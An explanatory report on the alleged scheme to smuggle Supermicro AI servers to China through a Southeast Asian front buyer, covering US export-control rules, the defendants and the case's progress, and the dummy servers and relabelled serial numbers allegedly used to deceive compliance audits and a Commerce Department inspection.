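# How alleged smugglers hid AI chips bound for China: the methods described at the April 2026 House hearing

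## The April 2026 hearing and the rules at issue

The United States requires a government licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged a growing number of people with shipping such chips there without one, often through Southeast Asia. On 16 April 2026, the House Select Committee on China heard from three outside experts at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The opening example at the hearing was one of these smuggling cases.

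The committee's chairman is John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), he said that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), and an alleged conspirator used a hair dryer to remove Supermicro serial-number labels, then put them on "fake server boxes". He said they also made fake servers to make US enforcement officers think the chips were in Southeast Asia when smugglers had already taken them to China. He described it as a $2.5 billion case that "would be the largest export control violation in U.S. history". His office published the statement as prepared for delivery, not as a transcript, but Michael Rosen, who attended the hearing, quotes the same opening words about smuggling in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026).

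The alleged scheme moved whole AI servers, which are computers built to train or run AI models, rather than loose chips. One server often holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used for AI. A serial number lets an inspector match a server on site to a sales record. Someone who moves the serial number label to a worthless replica can therefore pass the replica off as the real server.

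Moolenaar took the story from a federal indictment, but he seems to have misidentified who used the hair dryer. When the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the charges on 19 March 2026, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, it said the people with the hair dryer were Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and an unidentified "Broker-1", and it published surveillance stills of the two at work in a warehouse. That passage does not mention Liaw, and prosecutors do not place him in the warehouse. They accuse him of steering the orders and helping to run the scheme as a whole, which may make him legally responsible for what others did there.

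The $2.5 billion is roughly what "Company-1", the indictment's name for the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers, paid Supermicro between 2024 and 2025. People at the hearing tended to treat this purchase total as the amount smuggled. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the declared one. The U.S. Attorney's Office gave a figure for it covering only a few weeks, at least about $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period but give no total. It is quite possible that most of the $2.5 billion in hardware ended up there.

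### What the witnesses and the committee added

Of the three witnesses, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Washington policy group Silverado Policy Accelerator, had by far the most to say about smuggling. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) argues that computing power, more than talent, data or money, is what is holding China back in AI, which would make every diverted server matter. "Export controls govern legal trade," he wrote. "They do not stop smugglers." He reviewed the Justice Department's recent cases, including the Supermicro indictment and a case involving a Florida front company that allegedly shipped 400 older Nvidia A100 chips. Many of them, he found, involved an intermediary in Southeast Asia that passed the goods on to users in China. He noted that analysts and the Commerce Department had flagged that route long before, and he blamed its survival on "failures in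 enforcement".

Alperovitch wanted the government to make far more use of civil penalties, which it can impose on weaker evidence than a criminal prosecution requires and without the same delay. A company that escapes a criminal charge could still be fined, lose its export privileges, be removed from government procurement lists and be publicly named as a violator. He also supported using technology to check where chips are after they are sold. And he wanted the government to grant no licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China, which goes well beyond enforcing the rules at the time.

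Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave smuggling a much smaller role. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) lists it among several likely reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones, along with more efficient models, computing rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Chan did not dispute that the controls have made large-scale computing harder for Chinese firms to get. He thought them "only partial solutions" because they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry faster, and he wanted most of the American effort to go into energy, open models and research at home. The two men disagreed about how much even a perfectly enforced control would achieve. Better inspections would be among the most valuable things the government could fund if Alperovitch is right about computing power, but would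 only delay China's progress if Chan is right.

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, mentions chip diversion only in passing. Roughly half of it covers distillation, stolen trade secrets and the sabotage of training data, and much of the rest covers how the US government should prepare for such threats. Mahmood does ask Congress to commission a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, that would cover China's "computing access and diversion" among other things. The estimates in Moolenaar's opening statement are a good reason for that request. They put the number of illegally obtained chips in China anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, a range too wide to show whether smuggling is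 a nuisance or a main source of supply.

Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, also concentrated on distillation and asked the witnesses whether it was the most significant threat, according to the Select Committee Democrats (2026). The hair dryer, the labels and the dummy servers do not appear in any of the three written statements. The hearing publicized the method but added no new evidence for it, and the evidence of what happened in the warehouse is in the court case.

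The House Select Committee on China also published a report that morning, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). It found that Chinese buyers use "sophisticated smuggling networks" of disguised intermediaries and indirect shipping routes, and listed six cases between February 2025 and March 2026, including the Supermicro indictment. The committee judged enforcement under-resourced and largely reactive, with investigators often starting only after the goods have changed hands. It blamed capped civil penalties for the weak checks many exporters make on their customers.

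### Which exports need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive goods and checks where they go. Its regulations define an *export* as a shipment out of the United States and a *reexport* as a shipment of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. American-made goods stay under the regulations wherever they travel, so a firm in Malaysia that wants to send an American AI server on to Shenzhen needs the same permission as a firm in California.

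The alleged route in the Supermicro case included an export and two reexports. Servers often went first from the United States to the company's facilities in Taiwan, which was the export. The reexports were from there to Company-1 in Southeast Asia and then, allegedly, to China. Under the regulations, a shipment that leaves the United States and is meant to pass through one country on its way to a second counts as an export to the second.

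BIS first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions are based mainly on performance. Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip generally needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. This score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule, scores nearly 16,000. Servers that contain such chips also need a licence. The indictment in the Supermicro case covers the H100, its successor the H200, and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The licence requirement does not cover weaker chips. The House Select Committee on China complained that Nvidia's L20 and L2, which are near the threshold, could legally be exported to China,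 though sales of them had been limited.

In 2024 and 2025 the licence requirement also depended on the destination, which matters most here. It covered China, Hong Kong and a list of other countries that included Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, but not Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. It also depended on who owned the buyer, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having the servers delivered to a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. But a company headquartered in one of the unlisted countries could buy H100 servers for its own use, and the American seller needed no licence. In their announcement, the prosecutors place Company-1 in "Southeast Asia" without naming the country, and they identify the crime as moving the servers to China without a licence, not delivering them to Company-1.

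In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a rule that would have closed this gap by extending license requirements to most of the world. Compliance was due from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The sale's legality therefore depended on whether Company-1 was, as declared, the end user, meaning the party that would hold and use the servers. If it was, the sale was lawful without prior review by BIS, but if the real customers were in China, the sale was a crime. Because there was no licence application to review, it was left to the manufacturer's compliance staff and any inspections that followed to find out why this buyer needed so many servers.

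A very large order from Southeast Asia would not have looked absurd either. Chinese firms may lawfully rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, because the controls apply to shipments and not to remote use, and this demand has drawn huge quantities of hardware to the region. The House Select Committee on China cited reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company called Aolani to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion, which is about the total value of Company-1's purchases.

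The rules for China itself have loosened since the alleged shipments. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send chips such as the H200 to China with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse nearly all of them. It then moved to case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The conditions include a cap on volume. A BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) also lists export compliance procedures at the Chinese purchaser and independent testing of the product in the United States. Blackwell chips such as the B200 stayed off limits.

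Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 show approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived.

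Whether a chip counts as "restricted" depends on the model, the buyer and the date. An H200 sent to a Chinese company without a licence in May 2025 was contraband, but a year later the same chip could lawfully go to an approved buyer. The Washington Times (2026) suggested that such changes may make the Supermicro case difficult to prosecute. That argument looks legally weak, because the H200 still needs a licence, the new policy does not apply to shipments made in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that neither the defendants nor the manufacturer ever held a licence. It might carry more weight with jurors, who could wonder how serious the danger was if the government was approving H200 sales within a year. It would help the defence less with the B200s in the indictment.

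### The defendants and the state of the case

Prosecutors charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen then 71, co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, worked in the company's Taiwan office. Prosecutors give his title as general manager, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies him as a sales manager. Sun, 44, was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Chang and Sun are citizens of Taiwan. US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun on the day the indictment became public, but Chang was a fugitive.

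Each man faced the same three conspiracy charges, which punish the agreement to commit an offence. Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the licensing system, carries the longest maximum sentence, 20 years in prison. Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States and conspiracy to defraud the United States each carry up to five years. The fraud charge covers deceit that obstructs an agency's lawful work, which could include a staged inspection, even if no one cheated the government of money.

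Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors refer to it only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". They say the defendants deceived the company's compliance team, among others. In August 2026 Supermicro announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior management knew of the alleged scheme, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). It had also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The announcement gave few details of the findings, and other inquiries were still open. A federal grand jury in New York had demanded documents from the company, and in July authorities in Taiwan had detained four of its employees for questioning over sales to a technology company.

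Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reports that Sun entered the same plea at the same hearing and that the judge, Edgardo Ramos, set a trial for 2 November. Sun later changed his plea. In June, Liaw's lawyer told the court about the grand jury's subpoena to Supermicro and argued that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence. The trial was moved to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) and Gerut. No further change had been reported by early December 2026.

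On 8 October 2026 Sun changed his plea to guilty. He admitted four counts, one more than in the original indictment: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin wrote in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). That is six months after Liaw's trial date. Courts often delay sentencing a defendant who may testify against others, though neither report mentions Sun agreeing to testify. Liaw still denies the charges. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin.

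By pleading guilty, Sun admitted the elements of each count he pleaded to, but not every statement in the indictment, and his admissions apply only to him. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent unless a jury convicts them or they plead guilty. Below, "admitted" refers only to what Sun's four pleas cover. "Alleged", or a phrase such as "prosecutors say", marks a claim from the indictment or the prosecutors' summary of it. Statements from the hearing are attributed by name to the people who made them.

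## How a company in Southeast Asia posed as the buyer

Company-1 did buy the servers, placing the orders, taking delivery and paying Supermicro about $2.5 billion over two years. But prosecutors say it falsely claimed to be the end user, and the rest of the alleged scheme depended on that claim.

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define the parties to an export by their roles. The purchaser agrees to buy the goods. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives them at the end of the journey, while an intermediate consignee handles them on the way as someone else's agent. A freight forwarder arranges the transport. The end user is the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a university orders a server and runs it itself. But a forwarder or other intermediary can't be the end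 user, no matter how long it stores the goods.

Exporters who need a licence have to tell the government who the end user is. The Department of Justice (2023) explained in an unrelated indictment that applicants for a licence to supply a company on BIS's list of restricted foreign parties had to give the end user's name and address. The regulations also forbid false statements to BIS, including those made "indirectly through another person". Company-1's declared purchases needed no licence, so no official had to approve the name on the paperwork.

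Falsely naming Company-1 as the end user let the servers leave, but it also meant that Supermicro's records placed a large stock of them with one firm in Southeast Asia. Anyone who checked would expect to find them there, and the replicas that later appeared in Company-1's warehouses met that expectation. Company-1 had to appear to own the servers for as long as someone might check, and every new order added to the number.

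### The alleged route

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the demand came from China. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked closely with outside brokers who had customers there, and directed certain Company-1 executives to place the orders. Prosecutors say one of the seller's most senior salesmen was telling the buyer what to order, whereas in an ordinary diversion case a dishonest buyer deceives the seller.

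CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes the indictment, which alleges that the orders were used to "reserve and purchase large allocations" of servers with Nvidia GPUs. Supermicro had to approve those allocations internally, so the false end user had to satisfy people inside the company before any servers shipped.

Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. Up to this point, the paperwork would have shown real orders, real payments and delivery to the declared customer. Company-1, "in consultation with the defendants", then allegedly used a shipping and logistics company to repack the servers in unmarked boxes that hid their contents. The boxes went on to China. Prosecutors did not name the logistics company in their March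 announcement, nor did they charge it or any executive of Company-1.

On this account, Company-1 was a pass-through company, one that buys goods in its own name and forwards them to a hidden customer. The method is much older than AI chips. In an earlier case, the Department of Justice accused five men of presenting front companies as the buyers, end users and source of payment for goods bound for Pakistan. Company-1 appears to have been more substantial than those front companies. It rented warehouses, received the hardware and became one of Supermicro's larger customers, which would have made it harder to spot than a company that existed only on paper.

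Much of the case may depend on when the defendants chose the destination. The U.S. Attorney's Office says they used encrypted apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China the servers should go and how to hide the scheme. If they had already chosen a Chinese destination when a server left the United States, its first leg to Taiwan was an unlicensed export to China, because the regulations go by a shipment's intended final destination. But if Company-1 decided only later to resell the server, the offence would be the reexport, and the people who made the original sale could say they knew nothing about it. Liaw would find it very hard to explain any messages about Chinese delivery addresses sent before the orders were placed.

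### False records, leases and shipment holds

Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents and sent false messages to make Company-1 appear to be the end user. In the most specific public example, Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for the servers it was buying, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment.

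Those leases would have been useful because a company that could not say where its servers would run would have looked like a reseller. An eight-GPU server of the kind in the indictment sells for very roughly $300,000 to $500,000 and draws ten kilowatts or more. If most of the $2.5 billion went on such machines, Company-1 bought at least 5,000 and would have needed some 50 megawatts to run them all, as much as a large data centre uses. Few firms have that much spare power and cooling.

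As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, but Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and undermine the reviews, according to the summary. Passages quoted by CRN describe how the defendants allegedly responded to questions about the purchases, using encrypted apps to share draft answers that contained false information about the company's "sales and operations". They also "pressured" some members of the compliance team to authorise shipments, knowing that the servers would go on to China.

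According to the indictment, the compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments, and two people on the sales side got them moving again. If that is accurate, a comment quoted in Fortune (2026) is only partly right to describe the scheme as sophisticated and "apparently" undetected by the compliance function. One of the two was a co-founder who sat on the board, and a compliance officer would have had to be unusually secure in the job to keep refusing him. The false documents may have served less to persuade anyone than to give uneasy staff something to put in the file. No public evidence shows whether the documents or the pressure from the sales side did more to release the servers.

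Audits of the warehouses followed, and prosecutors say the defendants tampered with those as well.

### Liaw's alleged messages

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reported several messages that prosecutors attribute to Liaw. In January 2025, when BIS published the rule that would have extended licence requirements to most of the world, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote, "We can ship all your 512 x B200 by Feb," and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!"

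The rule's compliance date was in fact 15 May. Liaw may have counted the 120 days from the government's announcement on 13 January instead of from the rule's publication two days later. Gerut takes the 512 to mean individual GPUs, which would fill 64 eight-GPU servers. That would be a small part of Company-1's total purchases.

The messages about the deadline are not strong evidence of a crime by themselves, because lawful sellers also had a reason to hurry. Any seller with lawful orders in Southeast Asia would have wanted to ship them before a licence requirement took effect, if only to avoid the delay. But the new rule would also have required someone to apply for a licence for Company-1's servers and name the end user to BIS, which would have been a serious danger if Company-1 was only posing as the buyer.

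The later exchanges look worse for Liaw. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive allegedly sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to calm the executive and kept asking about GPU orders. A company that ran all its servers itself would have had little reason to worry about such an article. In August one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests for smuggling AI chips. Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis, then kept working with Chang and Sun.

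An emoji can mean several things, and prosecutors chose these extracts. Liaw's lawyers will presumably want the jury to read the surrounding messages, but it is hard to think of a context in which the March exchange would help the defence.

### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least about $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Supermicro assembled many of these servers in the United States, including all of those allegedly sent to China in that period.

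The place of assembly matters because Supermicro also builds servers in Taiwan and the Netherlands. US export rules can cover foreign-built servers if they contain advanced chips made with American technology, but a case is easier to explain to a jury when the server was assembled in California and shipped abroad.

News reports often merge the two sums. Reuters, for example, in a story carried by AsiaOne, reported that prosecutors had charged the three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. Officials encouraged this. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said in the March announcement that the men had conspired to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to buyers in China, which is more than the amount the same announcement gives for diversion.

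A statement by another FBI official, James Barnacle of the New York field office, exists in two versions. He refers to "hundreds of servers" in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, but to "significant quantities" in the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The vaguer wording is safer because $510 million would buy more than a thousand servers at the prices given above.

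Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer in the fourth quarter of the manufacturer's 2024 fiscal year, which ended that June, and brought in about $99.7 million, CRN reported from the indictment. Less than a year later, servers worth five times as much were allegedly diverted to China within a few weeks. Some of them may have been in storage for a while, so orders did not necessarily surge in that period. But it fell just before the May deadline that Liaw had allegedly been texting about, when one would expect a peak if the defendants were rushing to beat it.

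Prosecutors have not explained why they gave a figure only for those weeks. They may have better shipping records for that period. They also don't need a total to prove a conspiracy, since the jury will not have to decide how many servers arrived. The $2.5 billion also matters legally because payments for the servers passed through banks in the Southern District of New York, which presumably helps explain why prosecutors in Manhattan are trying a case about a Californian manufacturer and a buyer in Southeast Asia.

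### Signs of a later charging document

The indictment, *United States v. Liaw*, case number 26-cr-00100, was filed under seal on 17 March 2026 and became public two days later. It dates the sales to Company-1 from about 2024, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. But the Reuters report on Sun's guilty plea in October, carried by AsiaOne, dates the scheme from around October 2023. Sun also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to obstruct justice, a count not in the March indictment.

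A defendant can plead guilty only to a count that prosecutors have formally charged, so prosecutors must have filed a new charging document. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* attributes news of the plea to "newly unsealed court documents", which is consistent with a new filing. It could be a superseding indictment, which replaces the first one and may cover all three men. It could also be an information, a charge that prosecutors bring without a grand jury when the defendant agrees, and might apply to Sun alone. Reuters calls its source an indictment, but plea deals often involve an information. The difference matters most to Liaw, because a superseding indictment might charge him with obstruction of justice and cover a longer period of alleged conduct.

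BIS also tightened its chip rules in October 2023. According to Gerut, Liaw left Supermicro after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and as a full-time executive in 2022, and regained his board seat in December 2023. If the earlier date is correct, he was already taking part in the scheme, or at least working alongside people who were, when the other directors took him back.

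### Supermicro's response

On the day the indictment became public, Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and controls. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, as the company's shares fell by about a third. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) wrote that Supermicro appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three men, who had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

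Prosecutors agree that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team, but the company received the revenue. The U.S. Attorney, Jay Clayton, said the defendants had lied "all to drive sales and generate revenues". American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even when they break its rules. A company can therefore be liable for an executive who deceived it. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and their reasons are not public.

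Prosecutors had charged Supermicro itself once before, in a smaller, similar case. Gerut reported that in 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine, plus civil penalties of $125,400 to the Commerce Department and $179,327 in a settlement with the Treasury. Between 2001 and 2003 it had sent servers and parts to Iran six times through a distributor in Dubai. Officials said its senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. None of the founders faced charges. The company set up an export control programme during that investigation, so by 2024 it had about two decades of experience with the risk of a buyer in a third country.

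On 7 April 2026, Supermicro (2026) confirmed that an independent investigation into the matters behind the indictment had begun. Directors Scott Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner, and Tally Liu, who chairs the board's audit committee, oversaw it. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson carried it out with forensic accountants from AlixPartners.

The results came on 20 August. According to Supermicro (2026), the investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and selected sales to other buyers of restricted products. Their finding about what senior management knew covered only "current" members, so it excluded Liaw, who had already left. The investigators also did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". That could be true even if every allegation is correct, because the purpose of Company-1 would have been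 to make the sales indirect and keep the restricted parties unknown.

Supermicro added that its compliance staff had acted in good faith "with the support of management". This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which alleges that a senior vice president pressured those staff to release shipments, unless "management" also means only managers who were still at the company in August. The board adopted all of the investigators' recommendations for strengthening export compliance, but the announcement did not list them.

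Gerut pointed out that Supermicro had already cleared its managers once during the period of the alleged scheme. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as its auditor, board member Susie Giordano led a review that included 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Eleven transactions are a small sample for a company with billions of dollars in sales, and a review of records would have had trouble catching a scheme that allegedly relied on false records. The 2026 investigation had a large advantage because investigators knew from the indictment which customer to examine.

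The government has also sought evidence beyond the company's findings. Besides the grand jury in New York, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about its customers, including the customer in the indictment. Supermicro says it is cooperating.

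## How dummy servers and moved labels were used in inspections

Prosecutors allege that by mid-2025 Company-1 had paid for many servers that it could no longer show to inspectors. Supermicro's compliance staff planned to check on the servers that August, and the Commerce Department sent an officer in December. To pass both checks, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with dummy servers, which the U.S. Attorney's Office defines as "non-working, physical replicas" of the manufacturer's machines. Before the December visit, two people also allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the dummies.

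An inspector in a warehouse has to establish that equipment is there and that it is the equipment the manufacturer sold. A replica of the right size and shape, in the right box, makes it look as if a server is there, and a serial number makes it look like a particular server on the sales record. If the replicas had no serial numbers, an inspector could have counted them but not matched them to any order. The replicas were needed too, because an inspector who lifted a labeled but empty box would have known it was empty.

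Even together, the dummy servers and moved labels could deceive only someone who did not switch a server on. But Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, so inspectors would not have expected them to be running.

In the Supermicro case, labels allegedly made worthless goods look real, but labels can also hide real goods. In a case centred on Houston, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025).

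### Supermicro's audits in 2024 and 2025

A compliance audit is a check by the manufacturer's own staff or agents that a customer still holds what it bought. It is separate from the accounting firms' audits of Supermicro's books. Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (2026), which follows the indictment closely, describes two compliance audits of Company-1. News reports tend to treat them as one, but some of the best-known details come from different years.

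The compliance team began one audit in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to carry it out. He also worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Neither account mentions replicas in 2024. They may have been unnecessary because the auditor was cooperative, or because Company-1 still had enough real servers to show. The accounts also don't explain "friendly", which could mean anything from bribed to known for lax inspections. Supermicro continued shipping after the audit.

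The August 2025 audit was supposed to be more rigorous, and this time Sun and Chang allegedly staged replicas in Company-1's warehouses. Chang was allegedly helping to deceive his own employer's auditors, so he would have had a good idea of what they would look for. Gerut reports that Sun said the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a "20-person shuttle bus" between the hotel and the warehouse.

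Many workers were involved, and any of them could be a witness. Prosecutors have not said how much they knew, and someone hired for a few days to stack boxes might have noticed nothing odd. Even at $3,000 each, 2,000 replicas would have cost $6 million to make, about 1% of the value of the servers allegedly diverted that spring.

Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, according to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. Scannell calls this person "one of the compliance auditors", so another auditor may have inspected the warehouses in person. If nobody did, the replicas only had to look right in the photos and videos. The U.S. Attorney's Office has published photographs of some of the August replicas without saying who took them, and they may be among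 the ones Sun supplied.

Neither Gerut nor Scannell says whether the auditor who was entertained was also the "friendly" one from 2024, and prosecutors have not announced charges against any auditor. Supermicro says its compliance staff acted in good faith. But an auditor who let the customer pay for a day out, and accepted pictures from the customer's side instead of visiting, did the job very badly even if they did not suspect smuggling.

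### The count of 2,107 units

Sun allegedly texted Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and went on placing new orders within days, according to Gerut.

The sources disagree about how many of the units were fake. The U.S. Attorney's Office says the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers to deceive the compliance team, while Gerut writes that there were "hundreds" in August. The indictment passage about the replicas that CRN quotes gives no number. If all 2,107 units were replicas, "thousands" would be just about accurate for August alone. "Hundreds" could be right if some of the units were real, or if that figure covers only one of the warehouses.

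If each unit stood for an eight-GPU server, the real machines would have been worth roughly $630 million to $1 billion at the prices given earlier, less than half of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent over the two years. The difference may be partly because some orders came after August or because the audit covered only some of the purchases. Company-1 may also have said that the other servers were already running in data centres, a claim the allegedly false leases would have supported.

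Liaw's reply does not by itself show that he knew the units were replicas, since a sales executive would naturally be pleased that one of his largest customers had passed an audit. It is harder to explain why he heard the news from Sun. Supermicro's own compliance team was conducting the audit, so one would expect the result to come from them, not from an outside contractor who, prosecutors say, had spent the preceding days setting up the warehouses. The jury will probably hear more about what the two men wrote to each other that month.

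### The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025

In a post-shipment verification, US officials visit after export to check that the goods are in the place, and with the party, that the exporter declared. Deceiving the officer who makes the visit is legally more serious than deceiving Supermicro's auditors, because it can support the charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

For this visit, the defendants allegedly reused some of the August replicas, again at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The U.S. Attorney's Office says that beforehand, Sun and Broker-1 unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the replicas and the boxes, and repacked the replicas in Supermicro's boxes. They presumably used a hair dryer because warm air loosens glue.

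Prosecutors have not explained why the labels had to change. BIS may have asked about particular servers, in which case any numbers left over from Supermicro's audit would have been wrong. It is also unclear whether the stickers were originals from the real servers or copies.

Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the stills that prosecutors published come from that footage.

Gerut reports that Sun was also there to meet the BIS officer. He allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. His real name might have allowed the officer to connect him to Supermicro, where he was still a contractor. If the allegation is true, the officer was getting explanations from one of the people who had relabelled the stock.

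The outcome of the visit is not public. The U.S. Attorney's Office says only that the replicas were there "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, which would be true whether or not the attempt worked. It does not say whether the officer opened any boxes, compared serial numbers with a list or reported anything suspicious. On the night of the arrests, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that the fakes were used "to fool" a Commerce Department audit. That phrase describes the defendants' alleged aim and does not show that the officer was fooled.

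Prosecutors have not said how they got the footage either. The cameras could have belonged to the building's owner, to Company-1 or to a security firm, and investigators could have seen the recording before the visit or months later. If officials already suspected Company-1 at the time of the visit, the officer may have gone partly to see what it would display. If they did not, the deception may have worked that day and been discovered only when someone found the recording.

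The first possibility seems somewhat more likely. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the visit. Three months would be fast for a case that draws on two years of orders, payments and encrypted messages, so the investigation had probably begun by December. BIS was also one of the investigating agencies, along with the FBI. But this is an inference from dates, and BIS could have chosen Company-1 for a routine check because the company had bought so much.

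### How the hearing and the press described the episode

Moolenaar correctly described the main allegation, that people put serial-number labels on fakes so that US officials would think the hardware was still in Southeast Asia. But his mistake about who held the hair dryer could matter to Liaw. The evidence Gerut reports against Liaw on the inspections is the exchange of messages in August, and her account of the December visit does not mention him. Prosecutors may have more evidence against him that they have not made public, but the video is evidence of what Sun and Broker-1 did.

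Moolenaar's account also differs from the prosecutors' in some smaller details. He spoke of "fake server boxes", but prosecutors say the boxes were Supermicro's and the servers inside were fake. Company-1 might have had many spare Supermicro boxes, since its logistics company had allegedly repacked the real servers in unmarked ones. Moolenaar also said that the conspirators "created" the fake servers. Prosecutors accuse them of staging the replicas but have not said who built the replicas or where.

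His statement mentions only "U.S. enforcement officers" as targets of the deception. Prosecutors say the defendants staged the thousands of replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance team and later reused some of them for the Commerce Department. A listener could have thought the government's inspection was the only one, but the company had at least two earlier chances to notice the deception.

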